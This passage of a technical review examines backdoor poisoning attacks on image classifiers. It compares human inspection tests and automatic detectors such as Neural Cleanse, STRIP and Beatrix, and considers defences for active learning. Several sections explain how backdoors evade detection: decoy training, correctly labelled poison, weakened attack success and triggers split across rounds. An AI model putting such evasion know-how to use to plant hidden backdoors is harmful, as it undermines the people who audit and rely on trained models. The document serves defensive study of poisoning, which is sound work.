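In an inspection test, people decide whether an image is genuine. They know that some images are altered, and they may know how. If they still can't find the trigger, an annotator who is only naming objects will almost certainly miss it too. But an annotator may ignore a trigger that an inspector would spot at once.

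### Inspection tests of WaNet and LIRA

To test WaNet, Nguyen and Tran picked 25 road-sign images at random from GTSRB and made an altered copy of each. They mixed the copies with the originals and asked 40 people to judge whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers. They repeated this for four older triggers: a patch, a blended picture, SIG's stripes and a fake reflection. The participants first learned how each attack worked and what its images looked like.

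Doan and colleagues used the same design for LIRA, with 40 people and 25 road signs. Their results for the patch, blended, reflection and WaNet images are identical to those in the WaNet paper, so they probably reused those results and collected new answers only for LIRA.

Both papers report the share of wrong answers as a "fooling rate". The next table converts these rates into the share of altered images people caught and the share of originals they wrongly called altered. The difference between the two shares would be about zero for someone who was guessing.

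| Trigger | Altered images caught (%) | Originals wrongly flagged (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3 | 6.1 | 85.2 |
| Blended picture | 98.6 | 10.1 | 88.5 |
| SIG stripes | 97.3 | 2.6 | 94.7 |
| Reflection | 97.7 | 13.1 | 84.6 |
| WaNet warp | 61.4 | 17.4 | 44.0 |
| LIRA noise | 39.2 | 40.0 | −0.8 |

The warp was much harder to spot than the four older triggers, but the results do not support Nguyen and Tran's conclusion that people cannot detect it. Participants missed 38.6% of the warped images, which Nguyen and Tran consider close to the 50% expected from guessing. If participants had been guessing, they would have flagged originals and warped images equally often, but they flagged warped images more than three times as often.

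The choice of road signs may have helped the participants. In the two warped images that they caught most often, a round sign was not quite round and the edge of another sign was slightly curved. The same warp might be harder to see in a photograph of a cat, which has no standard outline. The participants also saw each sign twice, once warped and once not, whereas an annotator normally has no original to compare with.

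People were no better than chance at spotting LIRA's noise. Doan and colleagues attribute this to the noise being extremely faint and varying from image to image. The faintness alone may explain the result, because the noise changes each pixel by only about one brightness step out of 255. A fixed pattern that weak would probably be just as hard to see. Neither test compares fixed and varying patterns of equal strength, so the results can't show whether variation makes a trigger harder to notice.

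### Later studies of what people notice

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 20 attacks on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Ten were backdoor attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and ten were evasion attacks, which fool a model without poisoning it. They used three sets of questionnaires to test whether people could see the difference between an original image and its altered version, and whether experts and novices could identify an altered image without the original. The questionnaires drew more than 1,500 responses and 30,000 judgements.

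Most of the attacks made changes that people could see, although attack designers generally claim or assume the opposite. Liu and colleagues found that very few attack papers had tested this with people. They also compared the human judgements with 24 numerical measures of image similarity and quality. Some were useful guides, but a significant gap remained between an image's scores and how well the attack was hidden, so limiting pixel changes can't replace showing the images to people.

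Side-by-side comparison is a demanding test of visibility, since a real annotator doesn't have the clean version. *Megatron* (2024), which describes a clean-label attack on vision transformers, asked volunteers to rate how similar a clean image and its poisoned version looked on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning identical. More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9.

A trigger can also be visible without looking suspicious. The attack in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) adds a natural-looking object to each picture. In its inspection test, 40 people had to distinguish ten images with an added harness from ten that originally contained one. This tests whether the object seems to belong in the picture, which may matter more to an annotator than whether it is visible.

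Flaws already in an image may also hide a trigger. Xiang and colleagues argue that this makes triggers harder to identify in generated images than in natural ones.

### Trigger strengths in the active learning experiments

Zhi and colleagues describe ALA's poisoned images as undetectable to human annotators, but their program used stored labels in place of people. A stored label is correct even if the picture is too damaged for a person to recognise. Every image in ALA's pool is corrupted, and the search for high-entropy versions can damage the poisoned ones further, so real annotators would probably mislabel some images, both clean and poisoned.

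The inspection results also make it doubtful that ALA's triggers would escape notice. In Nguyen and Tran's test, people caught 97.3% of the SIG images, though the stripes in those images may have been stronger or weaker than ALA's. With ALA's settings, brightness can differ by 100 steps between the middle of a light stripe and the middle of the next dark one. ALA's other trigger, CL, comes with a perturbation of up to 32 steps, four times the limit that Liu and colleagues used for the same method. The corruption in ALA's pool might hide some of these changes, but confirming that would require a test with people.

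Mendez also uses stored labels and measures stealth only by the drop in clean accuracy, which does not depend on what the images look like. The comparison of pre-query and post-query poisoning uses the WaNet settings that Nguyen and Tran tested on people, $s = 0.5$ and $k = 4$, so an inspector might catch about 60% of those warped images, at least on road signs. The clean-label experiment uses a finer grid that the inspection test did not cover. Mendez's limits for LIRA are 20 and 40 times the limit in the test where people failed to detect the noise.

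In some of these attacks, annotators would never see the trigger, because a post-query attacker who changes the labels can alter the images after people have labelled them. Only someone who checked the finished training set could find the trigger, and the false labels might be easier to spot.

### Asking annotators to look for triggers

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest training annotators to recognise triggered images. It is hard to tell annotators what to look for, since an attacker can change the pattern. Even a good description may not be enough, because participants in the WaNet test knew about the warp and still missed 39% of the altered images.

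False alarms are a bigger problem when poisoned images are rare. Suppose a batch of 1,500 images contains 15 with WaNet's warp. At the rates in the inspection test, an annotator would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 258 clean images. Annotators who expected poisoning to be rare might flag fewer images, but they would then miss more of the warped ones.

Inspection looks more promising against ALA, which in one setting supplied about 45 of the first 100 images sent for labelling. At the rates for SIG stripes, an inspector would catch about 44 of those 45 and wrongly flag one or two clean images. The corrupted pool could make the stripes harder to see, but an inspector who found a few could stop the batch before the model trained on it.

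## Tests of automatic detectors on fixed and changing triggers

Nguyen and Tran reported that their input-aware attack (2020) and WaNet (2021) evaded the leading detectors of the time, but those results are now out of date. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a detector that caught at least 99% of images with input-aware triggers and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean images. Newer detectors can find many warping backdoors using only the model and a few clean images. They still do badly when the attacker poisons only 1% of the data or keeps the correct labels, as an outsider attacking an active learner would probably have to do.

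### Recovering a small patch from the model

Neural Cleanse, which dates from 2019, examines a trained model with the help of some clean images. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that moves clean images into that class:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ sets where the patch goes, $p$ is its pattern, and the last term penalises large masks. Getting the model to classify a frog as an airplane normally takes a patch large enough to hide most of the frog, but a few pixels may be enough if the model has a backdoor.

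The defender then looks for a class with an unusually small mask. The anomaly index is the distance between a class's mask size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. The defender treats an index above 2 as a warning. Suppose a ten-class model has a median mask size of 80 pixels and the median distance from that size is 10 pixels. A class with a 20-pixel mask has an index of 60/14.8, or about 4.

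This test assumes that one small pattern works on every image. A white square in the corner fits the assumption, but an input-aware pattern works only on the image it was made for, and no fixed patch can reproduce a warp. The test did not flag Nguyen and Tran's input-aware models. It also missed their WaNet models, which scored even lower than clean models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The input-aware attack and WaNet each needed a special training mode to evade Neural Cleanse. When Nguyen and Tran left out the input-aware attack's cross-trigger mode, the diversity loss still made the trigger patterns differ between images, but each pattern also worked on other images, and Neural Cleanse detected the model with an anomaly index of 9.43. Neural Cleanse also detected WaNet when it was trained without its decoys. For the airplane class, the search found only a few scattered points in that model, but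 a large airplane-like shape in a clean one.

Varying the trigger from image to image is therefore not enough to defeat Neural Cleanse. The attacker also has to stop any single pattern from working on many images. Both attacks did this by training the model on correctly labelled images with the wrong trigger.

### Blending an image with other images

STRIP, also from 2019, checks images as they reach a deployed model. It blends the suspicious image with $N$ random clean images, runs the model on every blend and averages the entropy of the predictions:

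$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for the $i$-th blend. A frog image blended with a truck image, then with a ship image, usually gets uncertain and varying predictions. If the frog image has a white square that remains visible in the blends, the model predicts "airplane" each time with high confidence, so the average entropy is low.

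STRIP relies on the trigger still working after the image is blended with another. Blending stops an input-aware trigger from matching its picture and disrupts WaNet's warp. In both papers, Nguyen and Tran found that triggered images had entropies in about the same range as images given to a clean model. They plotted the entropies but did not report how many triggered images STRIP would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

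### Looking for two groups within one class

Someone with the training data can compare the images within each class. In a dirty-label attack, the airplane class contains real airplanes along with frogs and ships that carry the trigger. The model gives them all the same label but may represent the two groups differently internally.

The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of a class vary most, then scores each image by its position along that direction. Poisoned images should have extreme scores. Activation clustering reduces the number of dimensions in the representations, splits each class into two clusters and measures how well separated they are. A clear separation suggests that the class contains poisoned images.

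Both methods work only when clean and poisoned images form separate groups. Nguyen and Tran computed spectral scores for 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,172 WaNet images, and the two sets of scores overlapped completely. They suggest that poisoned images stand out in older attacks because those attacks concentrate the backdoor in a few neurons, which WaNet does not do.

Counting labels can sometimes work as well as these methods. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, point out that relabelling 20% of a ten-class dataset as airplanes raises that class's share from 10% to about 28%. They left activation clustering and spectral signatures out of their comparison because neither does better than counting at that rate. At a 1% poisoning rate, the share rises only to 10.9%, and classes in an active learning batch are often unequal already, so counting would help little.

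### Fixed and input-aware triggers in one comparison

Ma and colleagues tested several detectors on fixed and changing triggers. For the fixed triggers, they trained 172 GTSRB models with BadNets patches, one for each combination of four patch designs and 43 target classes. For the changing triggers, they trained 43 models with the input-aware attack, one for each target class. They tested whether the detectors could identify the target class in each model. In a separate test, they measured how well the detectors could identify which of 4,000 images contained triggers, as half of them did.

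The paper gives recall (the share of poisoned cases caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were right). The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from those figures and the number of clean cases.

| Detector | What it judges | Fixed: caught (%) | Fixed: false alarms (%) | Input-aware: caught (%) | Input-aware: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 97.1 | 1.4 | 18.6 | 4.3 |
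| Activation clustering | Classes | 96.5 | 0.3 | 74.4 | 28 |
| SCAn | Classes | 95.9 | 0.1 | 44.2 | 2.3 |
| Beatrix | Classes | 97.7 | 0.1 | 95.3 | 0.3 |
| STRIP | Images | 86.7 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 32 |
| SentiNet | Images | 91.5 | 3.6 | 0 | – |
| Beatrix | Images | 99.8 | 3.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

SCAn tests whether the model's internal features for a class come from two bell-shaped distributions instead of one. SentiNet cuts out the region that most influenced a prediction and pastes it onto other images, so it needs a compact trigger that works across images.

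The older detectors all did much worse on input-aware triggers. Activation clustering still caught 74% of the target classes, but it also flagged an average of about 12 clean classes per model, which makes its alarms nearly useless. STRIP flagged a larger share of clean images than of triggered ones. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Neural Cleanse found 4 of the 10 target classes, and Beatrix found all 10. Abbasi and colleagues also report in their survey that many classical tools work on reusable patches but do poorly on input-aware triggers.

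One weakness of the comparison is that false-alarm rates vary widely between the tests. Clean images contain no trigger in either test, and defenders normally set STRIP's threshold on clean images, so its false-alarm rate should not rise from 2% to 32%. The threshold may have differed between the tests. MNTD, which judges whole models, detected 90.8% of models with fixed triggers but only 55.8% of those with input-aware ones. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from about 21% to 5%, so a looser threshold might have caught more of the input-aware models. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* avoids this problem by setting the thresholds for STRIP and spectral scores on clean images, with a target of 5% false alarms.

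The other weakness is that the fixed and changing triggers also differ in other ways. The fixed ones are small patches, while the input-aware patterns are spread over different parts of the picture and come from a generator that the attacker trains together with the classifier. Nguyen and Tran's experiment without the cross-trigger mode is better evidence about what defeats Neural Cleanse, because they changed only one part of the attack. For tests on whole models, *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* usefully pairs each backdoored model with a clean one that has the same architecture, training settings and random seed. The backdoors include a patch, a faint patch and WaNet.

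The paper's abstract also makes the older detectors look weaker than they were. It compares Beatrix's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.1% with 36.9% for the state of the art. The 36.9% is SCAn's score on GTSRB. MNTD scored 69.4% on that dataset, though its task was different because it judged whole models.

### How Beatrix detects triggers that vary

Beatrix looks at which features of an image the network detects together. At a given layer, a network has many channels, each of which responds to some feature at different positions in the image. If $v$ is the matrix of these responses, with one row per channel, the Gram matrix is

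$$G = vv^{\top}$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Beatrix also computes versions of $G$ after raising every response to a higher power, which gives more weight to the strongest responses.

These products preserve information that averages lose. For a vector of features $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}] = \mu\mu^{\top} + S$$

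Detectors that compare only feature means will miss a trigger if clean and poisoned images have the same mean. The Gram matrix can still show a difference in $S$, the way the features vary together.

To judge an image, the defender takes these steps:

1. Run the model on about 30 clean images of each class and compute their Gram matrices.
2. For each entry of the matrices, find the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. The normal range is the median plus or minus 10 MADs.
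3. Compute the same entries for the new image and compare them with the ranges for the class that the model predicts.
4. Measure how far each entry falls outside its range, as a fraction of the nearest limit, and average over all entries.
5. Flag the image if its average is higher than that of, say, 95% of clean images.

If the normal range for one entry is 80 to 120, a value of 150 adds 30/120, or 0.25, before averaging, and a value of 110 adds nothing. The cut-off in the last step sets the expected false-alarm rate at about 5%, and a defender can choose a stricter cut-off.

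To find the target class, Beatrix compares the flagged and unflagged images that the model assigned to each class. It tests whether the two groups' features come from different distributions, without assuming that either distribution is Gaussian.

Ma and colleagues found that eight clean images per class were enough for Beatrix to identify the target class. Detection still worked when up to 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images carried a trigger. Checking an image took about 35 microseconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP. Beatrix also identified the target class in a model backdoored with the steganographic attack, but this test covered only one model, released by the attack's designers.

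These tests did not include WaNet. Ma and colleagues counted three dynamic attacks, all of which use generator networks, and tested two of them. WaNet's warp might affect $S$ differently than a generated pattern does, so the 99% detection rate may not apply to WaNet.

### Testing how strongly a model can favour a class

Some newer detectors make no assumption about what the trigger looks like. MM-BD searches for an input, even a meaningless one, that maximises the margin between the model's raw score for class $t$ and its highest score for any other class. A backdoored model tends to reach an unusually large margin for the target class because it has overfitted to the trigger.

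A clean class can also reach a large margin if it looks very different from the others, which can cause a false alarm or hide the real target. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, deal with this by making the search avoid each class's natural features. Their version minimises

$$J_t(z) = -\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\Big]+\lambda\, C_t(z)$$

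where $z$ is the input, $g_k$ is the raw score for class $k$, and $C_t$ measures how much the input's internal features resemble those of clean images in class $t$.

A simple linear classifier shows why this should help. Suppose its weights for each clean class are a combination of that class's training examples. An input orthogonal to all those examples then scores zero for every clean class. The target class's weights also include triggered images from other classes, so such an input can score above zero for that class. The penalty $C_t$ applies a looser version of this idea to a neural network's internal features.

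Yang, Miller and Kesidis added the same penalty to other detectors, including Neural Cleanse. They report that it improved several of these detectors against various attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. One aim was to catch backdoors planted at low poisoning rates, which can produce a signal too weak for existing detectors.

They also designed an attack to make detection harder. It gives triggered images from chosen classes the target label and leaves the correct labels on triggered images from the other classes, so the trigger works only on images from the chosen classes. This attack was substantially harder to detect than an ordinary dirty-label attack. Much like WaNet's decoys, the correctly labeled triggered images narrow the conditions under which the trigger works. The trigger can stay the same in every image.

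### LoRA as Oracle

Arazzi and Nocera test how easily a model can be nudged towards each class. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W$ alone and adds a small correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ contain far fewer numbers than $W$. For each class $c$, they fit a correction and measure two things:

$$E_c=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert},\qquad C_c=\frac{\langle W,\Delta W_c\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}$$

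$E_c$ is the relative size of the correction, and $C_c$ is how closely its direction matches that of the existing weights. If the model already has a shortcut to class $c$, a small and well-aligned correction should be enough. The detector puts both measures on a common scale across classes, subtracts the size score from the alignment score, and names the class with the highest result.

The method fits one correction to clean images of the class and another to artificial images generated from the model. If both corrections point to the same class, the method names only that class. Otherwise, it gives a short list of classes.

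With 20% of the training data poisoned, the top-ranked class was the real target in 86.7% of models, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD, 79.6% for K-Arm (a faster search for recoverable triggers) and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. The tests covered patches, blended pictures and WaNet on four datasets and four network designs. The lead over MM-BD is uncertain because the margin of error on MM-BD's average was 4.2 points. MM-BD's results also varied much more, ranging on GTSRB from 0% for one network to 100% for two others.

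The overall figure is weak evidence about changing triggers because WaNet's was the only one tested. In a smaller breakdown by attack, the method named the right class for 86% of the BadNets models, 71% of the blended ones and 57% of the WaNet ones. These percentages are consistent with seven models per attack, which would mean six correct answers for BadNets and four for WaNet. Seven models per attack would be too few to show that WaNet's warp is harder to detect.

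Those identification tests used only backdoored models. The two probes also agreed on a supposed target for 25% of 48 clean models. This false-alarm rate was 41.7% for the ten-class datasets and 8.3% for GTSRB and CIFAR-100, perhaps because the probes are less likely to agree by chance when there are more classes.

The method also needs a heavy dose of poison, as the results on CIFAR-10 show:

| Poisoning rate | Target among the named classes (%) | Average number of classes named |
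|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 3.08 |
| 5% | 79 | 2.29 |
| 10% | 83 | 2.54 |
| 20% | 96 | 1.83 |

At 1%, picking three of the ten classes at random would include the target 30% of the time, so 42% is only a little better than guessing. Each rate below 20% is also based on only 24 models.

Narcissus, which adds one fixed pattern to correctly labelled images, was the hardest attack for all the detectors. Arazzi and Nocera's method and MM-BD each ranked the true target class first on one of four CIFAR-10 models. K-Arm did so on none of the four, and Neural Cleanse on neither of the two it was tested on. Arazzi and Nocera then tried three other ways of finding the target class, but all three failed because the differences between classes in clean models were as large as any trace of the backdoor. An attacker can therefore evade these detectors with a fixed trigger if the poisoned images are correctly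 labelled.

When the method flags several classes, Arazzi and Nocera propose removing the suspected backdoor from each in turn and keeping the repair that makes the attack fail. On one Narcissus model, repairing the true target class lowered attack success by 54 points, while repairing three others had no effect. It is unclear how a real auditor would measure attack success, since the auditor in their scenario has no triggered images and cannot activate the backdoor.

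Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to find by making it less reliable. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that a trigger-recovery detector no longer clearly picked out the target class when the attacker lowered the success rate of WaNet and LIRA backdoors.

### Why clean accuracy does not measure detectability

Mendez's experiments use none of these detectors. The thesis treats an attack as stealthy if it barely lowers clean accuracy, but a small drop is almost no evidence of whether a detector would find the backdoor.

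In Nguyen and Tran's experiments, the input-aware model without cross-trigger training matched the full version in both clean-image accuracy and attack success. Neural Cleanse flagged this model but not the full version. WaNet's decoys likewise had little effect on clean accuracy but greatly changed the detection result.

A model can score perfectly on the clean test set and still fail both Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, because clean accuracy depends on how the model classifies images without the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a shortcut that plays no part in classifying clean images, and activation clustering examines how the model represents the poisoned training images.

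Neural Cleanse might well have detected some of Mendez's backdoors. The thesis doesn't mention WaNet's decoys, and Neural Cleanse detected the version of WaNet without them. If the thesis's LIRA attack uses one pattern for all images, that pattern is also reusable, but it covers the whole image and so would not give a small mask. The lower poisoning rates and the short training in each round could make either backdoor harder to detect. Running Neural Cleanse on the saved models would show whether it detects them.

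### Filtering out the images that the learner wants

An active learner's owner is in a better position than someone who buys a finished model, because the owner can inspect the training images, their labels and every version of the model. But Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that active learning depends on finding images unlike those the model already handles well, so filtering out unusual images before training may also remove the images that would help most.

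The conflict is probably worst for filters that measure only how unusual an image is. If a self-driving car's model has rarely seen snow, pictures of snowy roads will produce uncertain predictions and odd internal features in the model, and pictures with a trigger may do the same. Discarding both would protect the model from the attack but also prevent it from learning about snow.

A filter that flags easy examples has the opposite weakness. *DLP* treats the images that are hardest to predict as clean and the most predictable ones as poisoned. This is reasonable once a model has learned the trigger, but both Double-Cross and Zhi and colleagues' ALA are designed to make poisoned images hard to predict. Early in training, such a filter could treat the images that the attacker tuned as clean.

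A person could review flagged images instead of discarding them all. Suppose a batch of 1,500 images contains 15 poisoned ones, and Beatrix works as well as it did on CIFAR-10, where it detected 99% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean ones. It would flag nearly all the poisoned images and about 71 clean ones. The reviewer could then look closely at 86 images instead of 1,500 and keep the useful clean ones in the batch. This might work for a visible trigger such as ALA's stripes, but people would miss many warped images even in the smaller set.

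### Training the model to ignore small changes

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested adversarially robust training, a defence that does not filter the data. The model learns to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, so it should also learn to ignore a trigger that makes only a small change.

They started from a published CIFAR-10 model trained to resist changes of size 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Its clean accuracy was 90%, compared with 95% for ordinary training. They did not use a stronger version because training against changes of size 1.0 would have lowered accuracy to 81%.

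Double-Cross reached 15.5% success against this model with a trigger scale of 0.75 and 23.2% with a scale of 1, compared with an average of 67.67% on ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Robust training appears to have weakened the attack considerably, although the stronger trigger had only 20 passes of retraining and might have done better with more. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that the attack still works well enough to do real damage.

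That conclusion needs a baseline, but the paper does not report how often the triggered images are classified as the target class before the attack. If the test included images of the target class, about 10 percentage points of the 15.5% would be unrelated to a backdoor.

Robust training may also help less against warping. Slightly shifting a sharp edge can change some pixels by a large amount, so a warp that is hard to see can exceed the pixel changes that the model was trained to withstand. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested only their own additive noise.

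Transforming images slightly at test time has also been suggested as a way to destroy the trigger, but it failed against the input-aware attack. When Nguyen and Tran smoothed the test images, clean accuracy fell from 94.65% to 69.30% while attack success stayed at 99.61%. Reducing the number of colours lowered clean accuracy to 85.81%, with attack success still at 98.76%.

### Using extra labels to find a backdoor

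Active learning can also be part of a defence. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. The defender has a trusted source of correct answers and searches for inputs on which the model's error is larger than on similar inputs. The defender then adds these inputs, with their correct answers, to the training set and retrains the model, which gradually weakens the backdoor.

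This can take many labels and a lot of computation. A less demanding version looks only at where the large errors occur. A model should be accurate near its training examples, so a large error close to many of them is suspicious. The defender can check this without knowing the training labels.

An ordinary active learner would not get the same protection, because a successful backdoor usually makes the model confident and wrong. A frog image with the trigger that the model confidently classifies as an airplane would rank low for labelling, even though labelling it correctly would help remove the backdoor. Sending a random sample of confident predictions to labellers could expose such errors, but only if the incoming data already included triggered images.

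### Running detectors in every round

An active learner could run a detector after every round, but the tests described here mostly used fully trained models and much higher poisoning rates. STRIP looks for a backdoor's effect on a model's predictions, and Beatrix looks for signs that an image does not belong to the class the model assigned to it. The model has not yet learned the trigger when the first poisoned images arrive, so if those images are correctly labeled, there may be little for either detector to find until the model has trained on them.

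The detectors also need trusted images, which are scarce at the start. Beatrix normally uses 30 clean images per class, or 1,290 for GTSRB's 43 classes, but Mendez's starting set for GTSRB has only 785 images. In one test, eight images per class were enough to find the target, and that would come to 344 for GTSRB. Even then, the detector would rely on the internal features of a weak model, since Mendez's ResNet starts at 30.7% accuracy on GTSRB.

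Repeated tests also give more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 rounds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{15}\approx 0.54$$

At the 8.3% rate that Arazzi and Nocera found for datasets with many classes, the chance of at least one false alarm across the rounds is about 73%. At the 41.7% rate for ten-class datasets, a false alarm is almost certain. The true chance is probably lower, because successive models share most of their training data and their errors would coincide more often than independent errors. The owner could wait until a detector flagged the same class in several rounds, but a real attack would then continue for longer.

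Triggers that change from round to round would make these tests harder to interpret. If an attacker planted a different piece of the trigger in each round, a detector that checked only the newest batch would have just one piece to detect, on perhaps 15 images. Checking the whole labelled set would cover all the pieces, but it would also mix 15 small groups of poisoned images, and activation clustering splits each class into only two groups. Neural Cleanse could do better, since it examines the model and might recover a single patch that combines the pieces. To test this, researchers could compare Mendez's split and strengthening triggers with a fixed trigger of the same final strength, using the same false-alarm rate in every round.
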